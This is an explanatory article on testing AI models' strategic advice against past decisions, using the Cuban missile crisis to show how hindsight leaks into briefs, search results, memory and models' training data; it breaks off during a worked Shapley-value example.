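# Testing AI strategic advice on historical decisions

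## Testing an adviser on decisions already made

Governments and armed forces have begun to ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice on strategy. They ask questions that a cabinet or a military staff used to settle alone, such as whether to answer a provocation with force, what to concede and how long to wait. One way to test the advice is a backtest, in which the tester describes a past decision as it stood at the time, asks the model for advice as if the outcome were still unknown, and compares that advice with what happened.

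Teachers used past decisions as exercises long before AI researchers did. In the case method, which grew out of law teaching at Harvard, a student takes the place of a person who once faced a hard choice and has to argue for a course of action. Teachers use the exercise to help the student learn, while testers of an AI adviser use it to get a measurement, which takes five steps.

1. Pick a decision point, which is a dated moment at which an identifiable actor chose among options that were open at the time. The Cold War is not a decision point. President Kennedy's choice on Saturday 20 October 1962 is.
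2. Write a dated brief: a description of the decision point that contains only what the actor could have known on that date.
3. Obtain the advice. The tester gives the model the brief and asks what the actor should do and why, usually several times over, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The danger at this step is hindsight leakage, any route by which information from after the decision date influences the advice.
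4. Compare the advice with the record, which covers both the option that the actor chose and the events that followed. The record stops there, since nobody observed what the other options would have led to.
5. Infer something about the adviser. Nobody can improve the old decision now, so the interest lies in how the same model would advise on a decision that is still open.

### Why testers turn to the past

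Strategic advice has no answer key, unlike a test of arithmetic or programming. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) notes that military planning rarely has a single right answer, and therefore tests whether models comply with a legal norm instead. Drinkall ran three models through 90 simulated crises and counted how often they chose civilian targets. This is a useful test, but a model could respect every rule of war and still recommend a disastrous campaign.

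Waiting to see how real advice turns out is slow and, in this field, can be dangerous. Pozniak and Sania (2026) observe in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that the consequences of a diplomatic decision may take months or years to unfold. Even then, they are hard to trace to any one choice. A state also cannot try out an unproven adviser in the middle of a crisis. History offers thousands of finished cases, many with the minutes, cables and intelligence reports that the participants had in front of them.

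Such tests are already needed in practice. Drinkall lists eight American defence programmes from 2024 and 2025 that use language models for decision support or probably soon will. One of them, Thunderforge, was awarded in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. It is meant to draft operational plans and wargame courses of action for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

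Public testing has not kept pace. Pozniak and Sania, of Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for work that evaluates or governs AI in foreign policy by screening 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026, nearly all by title and abstract. They judged 413 broadly relevant, but most of those concerned cyber operations, online influence campaigns or generic bargaining. Twelve papers met the strict criteria. Five dealt with real-world statecraft, and seven used games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization* as stand-ins.

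Twelve of 79,954 records is about 0.015 percent. The percentage means little, because the records include many machine-learning papers on other subjects, but the count itself is strikingly small. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because governments may run classified tests, as Pozniak and Sania acknowledge, and the twelve don't include a 2025 benchmark of models' diplomatic preferences by Jensen and colleagues, which the review cites. But the five direct papers cover several kinds of evaluation, including wargames and bias over territorial disputes, so only some of them can be tests on past decisions.

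In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had language models play the governments of 1914, of 1939 and of China's Warring States period under disguised names, and scored the resulting alliances, mobilisations and declarations of war against the real ones. They were testing whether the simulated states would behave as the real ones had, not whether a model would have advised any of them well.

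### Kennedy's choice in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis makes a good running example because so much of the argument survives on paper. On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy called in his closest advisers, and they argued in secret for most of a week. By the afternoon of 20 October, they had two rival drafts to show him, one for a naval blockade and one for an air strike. JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* record who argued for what.

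The intelligence briefing came first. Sixteen SS-4 missiles, with a range of 1,020 nautical miles, were operational, and their crews could fire them about eighteen hours after an order. Kennedy noted that about fifty would be operational by mid-December if the United States blockaded Cuba and left the sites alone. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, estimated that 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel were in Cuba. John McCone, the director of the CIA, conceded that nobody knew for certain whether the nuclear warheads had arrived. According to an intelligence estimate dated that day, the Soviet Union would not use force to push its ships through a blockade.

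Four options were in play, though not on equal terms.

| Option | Who pressed for it on 20 October | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | McNamara; Dean Rusk, Secretary of State; Adlai Stevenson, ambassador to the UN | Least trouble with allies, no surprise attack, less risk of provoking a military response | Slow, and it leaves the missiles already in Cuba where they are |
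| Air strike | General Maxwell Taylor and the Joint Chiefs of Staff; McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | The last chance to hit the missiles before the Soviets camouflage them | Would destroy two-thirds of them at best, kill several thousand Russians and perhaps lead to general war |
| Invasion | Nobody, as an opening move | Would remove Castro's government along with the missiles | Kennedy had opposed it until then; Stevenson opposed an air strike because he thought it would end in one |
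| Diplomacy | Stevenson, together with a blockade | A trade involving US missiles in Turkey and the base at Guantanamo might end the threat without casualties | Kennedy thought that giving up Guantanamo would look like fear |

The table simplifies the meeting, where several advisers wanted a sequence of actions. Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the President's brother, favoured a blockade first and an air strike if the Soviets went on building. McCone wanted a blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum. Sources differ on the Chiefs' position. The minutes record them recommending an air strike, while the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, a State Department summary, describes all of them arguing for a strike and then an invasion. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, had made the central objection to a blockade the day before. McCone's surviving account,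 *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19*, records Acheson arguing that a blockade would not remove the missiles, that they would therefore become operational, and that the United States could then never act again.

Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered preparations for an air strike within days in case the blockade failed. He announced the blockade on television on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine", a word Rusk had preferred at the meeting and that avoided the legal implication of a state of war.

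Some Soviet ships turned back on 24 and 25 October, but work on the missile sites continued, and on 27 October a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. That night Kennedy offered a public pledge not to invade Cuba. Through his brother, he also privately told the Soviet ambassador that the American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. The next morning the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw his missiles, and the Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963. The settlement therefore included much of what Stevenson had urged on 20 October, when Kennedy had refused to open with an offer on the bases. Members of the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations ranked the handling of the crisis as the tenth-best decision in US foreign policy history, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

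Kennedy's advisers were wrong about what was in Cuba, and it took thirty years for some of them to find out how wrong. From the late 1980s, as *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* recounts, Soviet and American veterans of the crisis, and later Cuban ones, met at a series of conferences and brought documents with them. At the one in Havana in January 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, a planner of the Soviet deployment, disclosed that it had included tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range arms for use against an invading force. The fullest tally comes from Soviet military papers that the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University, has published in English:

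- Almost 43,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, at least five times the figure that McNamara gave.
- The Soviets brought 98 tactical nuclear warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. They unloaded some of these only on the nights of 26 to 28 October, so the number ashore on the day of the decision was smaller.
- The first nuclear warheads had reached the island on 4 October, more than two weeks before McCone said that nobody could be sure of it. American intelligence did not detect a single one during the crisis.

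Whether Soviet commanders could have fired the tactical weapons on their own authority is still disputed. Gribkov said that they had received oral permission, but the Defence Minister never signed the written order, and on 27 October Moscow expressly forbade any use without its approval. The National Security Archive nonetheless concludes that the troops would in all likelihood have used them against an American landing. After learning of the weapons in 1992, McNamara put the chance that an invasion would have started a nuclear war at 99 percent. No document can confirm that number because the claim is counterfactual: the invasion never took place.

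### Advice and forecasts

Much of what the advisers said on 20 October was forecasting rather than advice. Advice tells an actor what to do, such as "Blockade Cuba", while a forecast states what will happen, such as "The Soviets will not force the blockade". The two are easily confused because nearly all advice rests on forecasts, but even a correct forecast does not determine what to do. Theodore Sorensen, the President's special counsel, remarked that everyone seemed to agree that the Russians would not break through by force, and he took this as a reason to choose the blockade. Taylor did not contest the forecast but still wanted the air strike, because a blockade would do nothing about the missiles already on the island. They disagreed about what the United States needed to achieve and which risks it could bear.

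Other forecasts were conditional. Teaching American History's *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba* reproduces an estimate from that October of how Moscow would probably respond to different American moves. This kind of forecast is the closest to advice, because a president can compare the predicted responses and choose the move with the least alarming one. Only the forecast for the move he chooses can then be checked against what happened.

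The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It takes the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

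It can be tried on two forecasts from the crisis. One is the estimate about the blockade, which proved right. The other dates from 19 September 1962, when the US intelligence community judged that the Soviets were unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. That judgment was wrong, but *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), written by the chief of the board responsible, defends it. Both estimates were in words, not numbers, so the probabilities below are invented.

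- 90 percent that the Soviets will not force the blockade, and they did not: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 80 percent that they will not send strategic missiles, and they did: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The average is 0.325, which is worse than saying 50 percent both times, because squaring the errors makes one confident mistake raise the average far more than one confident success lowers it. A recommendation such as "blockade Cuba" can't be scored this way, because it carries no probability and no event would count as its coming true.

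When an answer is recorded matters as much as what kind of answer it is. When the analysts wrote on 20 October that the Soviets would not force a blockade, Kennedy had not yet announced one and the ships were still on their way. This was a prospective test, in which the forecaster records an answer before anyone knows the outcome. A language model given the same question today, with a brief that stops at 20 October 1962, produces a retrodiction, which states an outcome that has already occurred using only earlier information. Its answer might match the analysts' exactly and receive the same Brier score. But the analysts could not have looked up the result, while a tester has to show that the result did not influence the model's answer. Advice can also be tested in either way. A tester can record what a model recommends today in a dispute that is still running and wait, perhaps for years,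 to see how it ends, or can put a hundred old disputes to the same model in an afternoon.

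## Choosing past decisions and writing a brief with only the facts of the time

Famous disputes such as Munich, Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis make poor test cases, although they are the easiest to find. A language model's training data contains more text about them than about almost any other decisions, so the model can very probably give their outcomes. They also became famous largely because of how they ended, so a tester who picks them has used the outcome to choose the case.

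Cases with surprising outcomes are the most exposed to leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage mathematically and find that it concentrates on outcomes that surprised most forecasters and that the training data covered well. The Soviet missiles in Cuba fit both descriptions. According to the transcript in the University of Virginia Press's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Kennedy remarked that evening that not many of his circle had expected the missiles, and Bundy named one exception, McCone.

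### Choosing cases without looking at the outcome

An adviser on live decisions does not know which ones will turn out to matter. In *Predicting History* (2019), Risi, Sharma and colleagues measured how well American diplomats of the 1970s could pick them out. They scored 1,952,029 State Department cables from 1973 to 1979 by how important each cable's author had apparently thought it, using 22 labels such as its level of secrecy and whether the author had flagged it for the President or the Secretary of State. They then checked which cables the State Department's historians had selected, decades later, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official record of American foreign policy. The historians had selected 1,723, or 0.09 percent.

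The diplomats' labels gave some indication of which cables historians would later select. When the researchers mixed the selected cables with an equal number of others, the scores separated the two groups well. But among all two million cables, the highest-scoring ones were only four percentage points more likely to be included in the official record than the lowest-scoring ones. In a test on 1979 alone, the scores picked out 17 of the 168 cables that historians later selected, along with 753 that they did not.

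A machine-learning model that also used the text of the cables, and was trained on the historians' selections for 1973 to 1978, did somewhat better. It found 27 of the 168, with 173 false alarms. One of the selected cables it ranked lowest was about a State Department policy against hiring gay people. The department had filed the cable as an administrative matter, but scholars now read it as part of the history of gay rights.

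These figures probably understate how well people in the 1970s could judge what would matter. Historians print a few cables to represent a long negotiation, so a cable on the right subject can count as a false alarm, and 83 of the model's 173 false alarms were of this kind. Risi and colleagues also had to infer the diplomats' ratings of historical importance from labels meant for routing and security. In *Mining events with declassified diplomatic documents*, Gao and colleagues (2020) found that the main surges in cable traffic matched events in standard reference works on the decade. People at the time could apparently tell that something large was happening, even if they couldn't tell which cables about it would matter.

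The tester can therefore choose cases by a rule fixed before anyone looks up what happened next, such as taking decision points from surges in the traffic or every tenth item on a cabinet's agenda. Many of these cases will be dull and some will have led to nothing, as is true of most questions that reach a foreign ministry. There will also be less evidence to judge the advice against, because few historians have reconstructed what followed from, for example, a minor fisheries dispute.

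A famous decision may not have made much difference. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) estimated how four schools of American thought on China would revise their forecasts if disputed past decisions had gone the other way. Most forecasts barely changed. This was a pilot project, and the estimates were the researchers' own judgments of what other people believe, so they can't settle how much the decisions mattered. But if a famous decision changed little, the events that followed are weak evidence of whether the advice before it was good.

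Sealed archives are another source of cases. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which organisers collect newly released documents, describe the context to historians who have not seen them, and ask what the documents will show. The British National Archives, for instance, holds back many government papers for twenty years. The proposal is for human experts, but it would also suit language models, since no model can have trained on a paper that was still under embargo. The result of a decision is usually public long before the file opens, so sealed papers are more useful for testing judgments about something hidden, such as what the other government intended.

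### Questions that reveal their own answers

A question can reveal its answer just by being asked. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this logical leakage in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. In their example, a time traveller from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be known until 2040.

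Paleka and colleagues give a more realistic example, the 2021 question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given this question in 2025 can work out that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health. The tester already knows the answer, and a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. The researchers found the same flaw in published test sets. In one, at least 3.8 percent of the questions had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting, and in another at least 10 percent were trivial for a similar reason.

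They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked on the day of the test. "Will the Soviet missiles leave Cuba before the end of 1962?" meets this requirement because either answer would be on record by now. "Will the crisis end in a general nuclear war?" is a bad question because a model can infer that the answer is no from the fact that someone survived to ask it.

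Questions written after the event can also give away their answers, because people write them about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a test question that nobody would have thought to ask in October 2024, on whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November. Simple classifiers could use such shortcuts to guess the answers in that question set with more than 80 percent accuracy.

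If a tester collects only famous blunders, a model can do well by recommending the opposite of whatever the actor seems inclined to do, without understanding any of the cases. A usable set therefore includes decisions that turned out badly, decisions that turned out well, and some that had no visible effect.

### Building the brief

After choosing a case, the tester should first set an exact date, because a decision can change within days. The decision in the Cuban crisis changed between Tuesday 16 October, when Kennedy first met his advisers about the missiles, and Saturday 20 October. Taylor's notes of the first meeting, in the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, record that Kennedy was certain the United States should at least take out the known missiles. The State Department's *October 1962* lists documents from the days between.

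| Moment | How the participants framed the choice | Where the blockade stood |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October, morning | Bomb only the three missile bases, or a wider set of targets? | Taylor wanted one in addition to air attacks; Kennedy listed it as an open question |
| 16 October, evening | McNamara set out a political approach, a blockade and military attack; Kennedy numbered only kinds of attack | McNamara called it a course "we haven't discussed", with major defects |
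| About 18 October | Staff papers argued for a limited strike, a blockade and an invasion | It had a paper of its own |
| 20 October | Blockade or air strike? | McNamara, Rusk and Stevenson backed it |

To recommend a blockade from a brief dated Tuesday 16 October, a model has to come up with an option that the people in the room had barely considered. With a brief dated Saturday 20 October, it only has to choose between two finished drafts.

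The brief can include only documents that existed on its date and had reached the person deciding. The U-2 photographed the missiles on 14 October, and Kent writes that his analysts realised on the 15th that their estimate had been wrong. Kennedy's first meeting about the missiles was on the 16th. A brief for Kennedy dated the 15th therefore has to leave the photographs out, although they were already in Washington.

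A harder case is McCone's 19 October memorandum to the members of the US Intelligence Board, in which he wrote that the President's advisers would probably settle on a limited blockade. It predates the decision, but it was addressed to other people, and including it in a brief for Kennedy would reveal his choice. Several other papers on the State Department's list are undated, so the tester has to date them from other evidence or leave them out.

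Decision-makers sometimes received a garbled version of the intelligence. On the evening of 16 October, General Marshall Carter, speaking for the CIA, told Kennedy that the agency's estimators had thought missiles in Cuba would not improve the Soviets' position. The transcript's editors point out that the estimate of 19 September had described a considerable military advantage. A faithful brief includes what Carter told Kennedy and, if it also quotes the estimate, keeps the two separate.

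Figures should appear as people first saw them, without later corrections. A brief for 20 October should keep McNamara's estimate of Soviet personnel, although it was far too low, and leave out the tactical nuclear weapons. The same applies to economic data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, the American energy company, which later drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer carry the original figures. A model advising an investor in early 2000 should be given the false profits that the investor saw.

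The brief ends with a list of the options under discussion at the time, each described at about the same length and with its supporters' arguments. The tester leaves out any option that nobody had raised, however sensible it looks now. The tester can also ask the model for its own proposals before showing it the list, to test its ability to think of options separately from its ability to choose among them.

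### How true facts give the ending away

A brief can follow all these rules and still leak, because somebody has to decide which facts go in. These two summaries of 20 October 1962 use only facts and arguments that were in front of Kennedy:

- Intelligence analysts expect the Soviet Union not to force its way through a blockade. An air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best and kill several thousand Russians. The United States has missiles of its own in Turkey, and Stevenson believes that a trade involving them might end the threat without casualties.
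- Sixteen missiles are operational, and about fifty will be by mid-December if the United States only blockades the island. A blockade does nothing about the missiles already there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend an air strike, and Taylor warns that this is the last chance to hit the missiles before the Soviets camouflage them.

Most readers of the first summary would probably recommend a blockade and a secret deal over the missiles in Turkey, which is how the crisis ended, while most readers of the second would recommend bombing. A model that gave the "right" advice after reading the first summary might only be following its selection of facts.

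A writer who knows the ending will unintentionally write something closer to the first version. The missiles in Turkey look important today because historians know that Kennedy traded them away. He hid the trade even from his predecessors. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts that, within hours of the settlement, he told Harry Truman that "we rejected that". Anyone who wrote a brief in 1963 and believed him would have had less reason to mention Turkey, although the facts of 20 October were the same.

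The problem is even larger for an earlier decision, such as whether to expect Soviet missiles in Cuba at all. Human observers had sent in more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months to 14 October. Kent writes that the CIA's Inspector General could later connect eight of them with the missiles, and he himself thought that two or three at most should have "stopped the clock". None of these had arrived when the analysts finished their estimate on 19 September. Aerial photographs had also shown that many of the observers were wrong. A brief for early October that quoted three accurate reports and left out the other thousand would contain nothing false, but it would make the right conclusion obvious.

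The usual remedy is to have someone who does not know the outcome choose the facts. Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, calls the problem "briefing-selection leakage" and advises keeping the author of the brief apart from the scorer. It is almost impossible to find an author who does not know how the Cuban missile crisis ended. Less than three years after the crisis, Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, already found the atmosphere of that autumn almost as hard to recall as the weeks before the Japanese attack of 1941. For a minor dispute from 1974, the tester could hire a researcher who has never heard of it and supply only papers dated before the decision.

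If everyone who could write the brief knows the outcome, the tester can use a mechanical rule to make some of the choices. For example, the tester might provide the complete minutes of the last meeting before the decision, or give each subject as much space as the participants gave it. This reduces the author's influence but doesn't fully remove hindsight, because published collections are also selected. The historians who chose 0.09 percent of the cables for the official record knew how the 1970s had turned out. It also helps to show the finished brief to a few people who don't know the case and ask them to guess the outcome. If their guesses are much more accurate than the participants' predictions were, the brief probably gives the outcome away.

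### Date filters on search engines

Many AI advisers look things up while they work, so a tester also has to keep them from finding out online how the decision turned out. The common method is to use a search engine's date filter, which is supposed to return only pages from before a chosen day. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting website Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries through Google and DuckDuckGo, with the filter set to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then graded every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

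Google returned at least one page with major leakage for 71 percent of the questions, and a page that gave the answer outright for 41 percent. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 percent. The model's grades matched those of human graders exactly on about 76 percent of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the rest differed by a single grade. The leakage percentages could be off by some points, but errors of that size would not change the conclusion that the filters fail to prevent leakage.

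Later information got through in four ways:

- Owners update old pages. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, passed a filter set to November 2021 and listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new links. Beside a harmless article from 2016, a box of related stories mentioned a North Korean launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- Silence can be informative. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, so a model could infer that none had broken out by 2024.
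- Dates on pages can be wrong. One page that gave 2020 as its last update stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

To measure the effect of such leaks, El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the end of its training data. Without search results, its Brier score was 0.244, hardly better than always saying 50 percent. Its score was 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly, so almost all its apparent skill came from the leaks. The experiment exaggerates the average effect of the leaks, because the researchers used only questions for which a page gave away the answer, and the same model both graded the pages and made the forecasts.

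Leaks were also more common for older questions. About 46 percent of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27 percent for questions from 2025. For a decision from 1962, a date filter is close to useless because every web page about it was written decades after the event. Even original documents can contain later notes. The transcript of Kennedy's meeting on 16 October includes a footnote about the arrest, six days later, and eventual execution of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who passed secrets to the United States. A tester has to remove such notes before using the text in a brief.

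The order of search results can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a filter that excluded everything from 2020 onwards. The results leaned heavily towards American politics, which the date became associated with only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to dates before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. They treat these examples as strong hints, since nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018 for comparison.

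### Snapshots, vintages and memory

Some testers add further filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters by date, then has a language model check each remaining page for later information, and blocks certain web addresses altogether. For Wikipedia, it retrieves the article as it stood before the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues note that filtering by content can make a forecaster look better than it would have at the time. Before its update, a page may have contained evidence that pointed to the wrong answer, and discarding the whole page removes that evidence too.

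A stored snapshot avoids this because it preserves the page as it was. In *Backtesting with LLMs*, the forecasting company FutureSearch explains that it collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question while the outcome is still open. Its models later search this collection without internet access. But El Lahib and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the system used live Google searches to rank the stored pages, so the ranking still reflected present-day relevance. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple word-matching or an older ranking model instead, though these give worse results. El Lahib and colleagues also recommend snapshots, but they did not test how much leakage snapshots prevent.

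Snapshots have to be taken in advance, so they suit decisions from recent years. For older decisions, testers have to use the archive folder instead. The equivalent for statistics is a data vintage, which is a series exactly as it stood on a given day. An archive of vintages keeps every release with its publication date, so a tester can retrieve the 1998 growth figure as a minister would have read it in 1999. Cutting off a current series at the decision date is not a substitute, because the remaining figures still include corrections made after that date.

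Correctly dated documents are not enough if the adviser has a memory. Many systems keep notes, past searches or records of earlier requests and use them in later tasks. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (September 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a tester freezes the documents at the right date but builds the memory from the complete log. They ran every request twice with the same documents and search method, once with only the system's records of earlier requests and once with records of later requests as well. Adding the later records raised the share of relevant items among the first 100 results by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points, and the gain appeared in all twelve combinations of settings.

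In these runs, a memory limited to records from before the request made the search worse than no memory at all. Leaked later records hid between a third and a half of that damage. Zhou and colleagues measured searches for tables and passages, mostly in an artificial order, so the size of the effect on strategic advice is unknown. Testers can easily apply their safeguard there by timestamping every memory entry, logging which entries the system uses, and rejecting any run that uses an entry from after the request.

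If a model keeps notes across a series of historical cases, the tester must also check each note for facts from after the next brief's date. Suppose a model advises on the Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961, the tester tells it what followed, and it saves a note that the failed invasion helped bring Soviet missiles to Cuba. The next brief is dated 19 September 1962, when American intelligence still thought such missiles unlikely. The model's notes already contain the answer, even though the tester ran the cases in the right order and dated every document correctly.

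## How a model's knowledge of the outcome enters its advice

A model may remember from its training data how the crisis ended, even if the brief stops at 20 October 1962, nothing in it hints at the ending, and the model has no search engine or notes from earlier cases. Researchers have tried telling models to ignore what they know, disguising the case, checking the date of every fact in a model's explanation, and putting a false date on the question to see whether the answer changes. They have tested these methods mostly on forecasts rather than advice.

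### Skill and memory give the same answer

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) treats this as a problem of identification, the statistical term for whether data could ever reveal the quantity someone wants to know. The tester wants the answer the model would have given if its training data had ended on the decision date, but has only the answer of a model whose training data continue for years past that date.

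If a model's answer matches what happened, the model may have reasoned well or remembered the outcome. If it doesn't match, the model may have reasoned badly or imitated people of the period, whose beliefs it has read about. For example, a model that recommends an air strike on Cuba could be reasoning independently or repeating General Taylor's advice. Any answer is therefore compatible with any level of skill, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the answer gives the tester no information about the model's skill.

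Tests of memory have a similar limit. If a model can give the date on which Khrushchev backed down, it has the outcome in memory. If it can't, it might still give the date when asked in different words, so a failed test does not show that the memory is absent. Retraining a model to forget the outcome does not solve this, because nobody can tell from its answers alone whether it has lost the information or learned not to show it.

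A model's memory of past data can be very exact. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023, for monthly US unemployment rates since 1990. Its average error was 0.03 percentage points for months before that date and 0.26 for months after it. The researchers trust only tests that use events from after a model's training data end, or that use models trained only on text from before the events.

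The proof is about what a tester can infer from an answer without further assumptions. Researchers can still estimate average leakage by comparing a model's answers on many questions whose outcomes it could have learned with its answers on many whose outcomes it could not. This comparison can show that a test is contaminated, but not which answers came from memory.

### Telling the model to forget

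The simplest remedy is an instruction such as "use only information from before 1 January 2023". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this simulated ignorance with real ignorance of the outcome. The researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so every model could have learned the answers. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have. The researchers asked the questions with and without the instruction, and with and without a request to reason step by step.

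Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have learned than on the other set. They kept 52 percent of that advantage when given the instruction. If it had worked, they would have scored about equally well on both sets.

Human forecasters on Metaculus found the two sets of questions almost equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the worse results on the later set. But the pretended date was at most about sixteen months before the early questions resolved and at least two years before the late ones, so even a model that kept perfectly to that date might do worse on the late set. Comparing two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024, avoids both problems. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data run to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data end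 in September, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions whose outcomes neither could have learned in training.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the scores once the instruction was in place. An automated check found no reference to later facts in more than 98 percent of the resulting explanations. The three models with special training in reasoning made the fewest such references, but they also had the largest remaining advantage, 0.097 on the Brier scale compared with 0.067 for the other six.

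A model's explanation may not reveal whether knowledge of the outcome influenced its answer. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, it reasoned that such ceasefires are rare and suggested a starting point of 10 to 20 percent, but then answered 4 percent. The lower figure could have come from careful forecasting or from knowledge of what happened in 2023.

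The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, the subjects that matter most for strategic advice. It removed only 33 percent of the advantage there, compared with 91 percent on business questions. The researchers suspect that models memorize elections and wars more thoroughly because the press covers them heavily. If so, knowledge of famous crises is probably even harder to suppress.

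In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 on four tasks, each with a pretend date. One task was to predict a share price a year ahead. They counted an answer as leaked if the model could recall the true price and its prediction came within 3 percent of it. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information cut its leakage rate from 87 to 7 percent. But its average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from about 72 to 491 dollars, so leakage fell partly because the model gave very bad predictions.

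The instruction had little effect on leakage in open-ended tasks. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for facts about a topic as of a certain date, leakage fell from 12.5 to 10.2 percent. When they asked for notable research papers, it rose from 82 to 86 percent. Strategic advice is more like these lists than like a share price, because the model has to choose what to mention.

Instructions may fail partly because much of the text a model learns from has no clear date. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past US growth rates as the government first published them. Its answers blended the first figures with later revisions. A model told to answer as if it were 1999 may therefore rely on a growth figure that nobody had in 1999, without any sign that it is breaking the rule. Putting the original figures in the brief reduces this risk for those figures,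 but not for the rest of what the model learned about the period.

### Removing names and dates

Masking means replacing names, places, dates and numbers with neutral labels so that the model can't recognise the case. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried it on earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss their results with investors. One call mentioned production bottlenecks, a large order, political events and a change in the tax laws, with the place names masked. GPT-4o identified it as furniture maker Ethan Allen's call for the first quarter of 2018. It named the company in every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also got the quarter and year right 93 percent of the time.

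Even when a model can't name the case, it may recognise enough to benefit from hindsight. If a masked call describes falling orders and nervous banks, the model could connect it to the 2008 recession without identifying the company.

Famous strategic decisions are even harder to disguise. WarAgent gave the governments of 1914 invented names but kept the pattern of alliances. Any current model would probably recognise the Cuban missile crisis from "Country A discovers that Country B has secretly placed missiles on an island near A's coast". Removing the island, the missiles and the ships as well would leave little to advise on. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that poor performance on a heavily masked case is uninformative, because the model may lack either the ability or the necessary facts. Masking should work better for a fisheries dispute that resembles dozens of others and that few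 people have written about.

### Dating each claim in the explanation

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check the model's explanation instead of the question. They split the explanation into single factual claims, find the earliest date each claim could have been public, and mark a claim as leaked if that date is after the cutoff. Then they measure how much each claim contributed to the prediction, because a leaked fact matters more if it affected the answer.

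For this they use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Suppose that a model, with a brief dated 20 October 1962, predicts that the Soviet missiles will leave Cuba before the end of the year. Its explanation makes two claims. The first is that intelligence analysts expect the Soviets not to force a blockade, which was available that day. The second is that Khrushchev has announced a withdrawal, which happened on 28 October. The tester asks the model to predict again with each combination of claims, and gets these invented results:

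| Claims the model may use | Probability it gives to the right answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Analysts' estimate only | 60% |
| Withdrawal only | 90% |
| Both | 95% |

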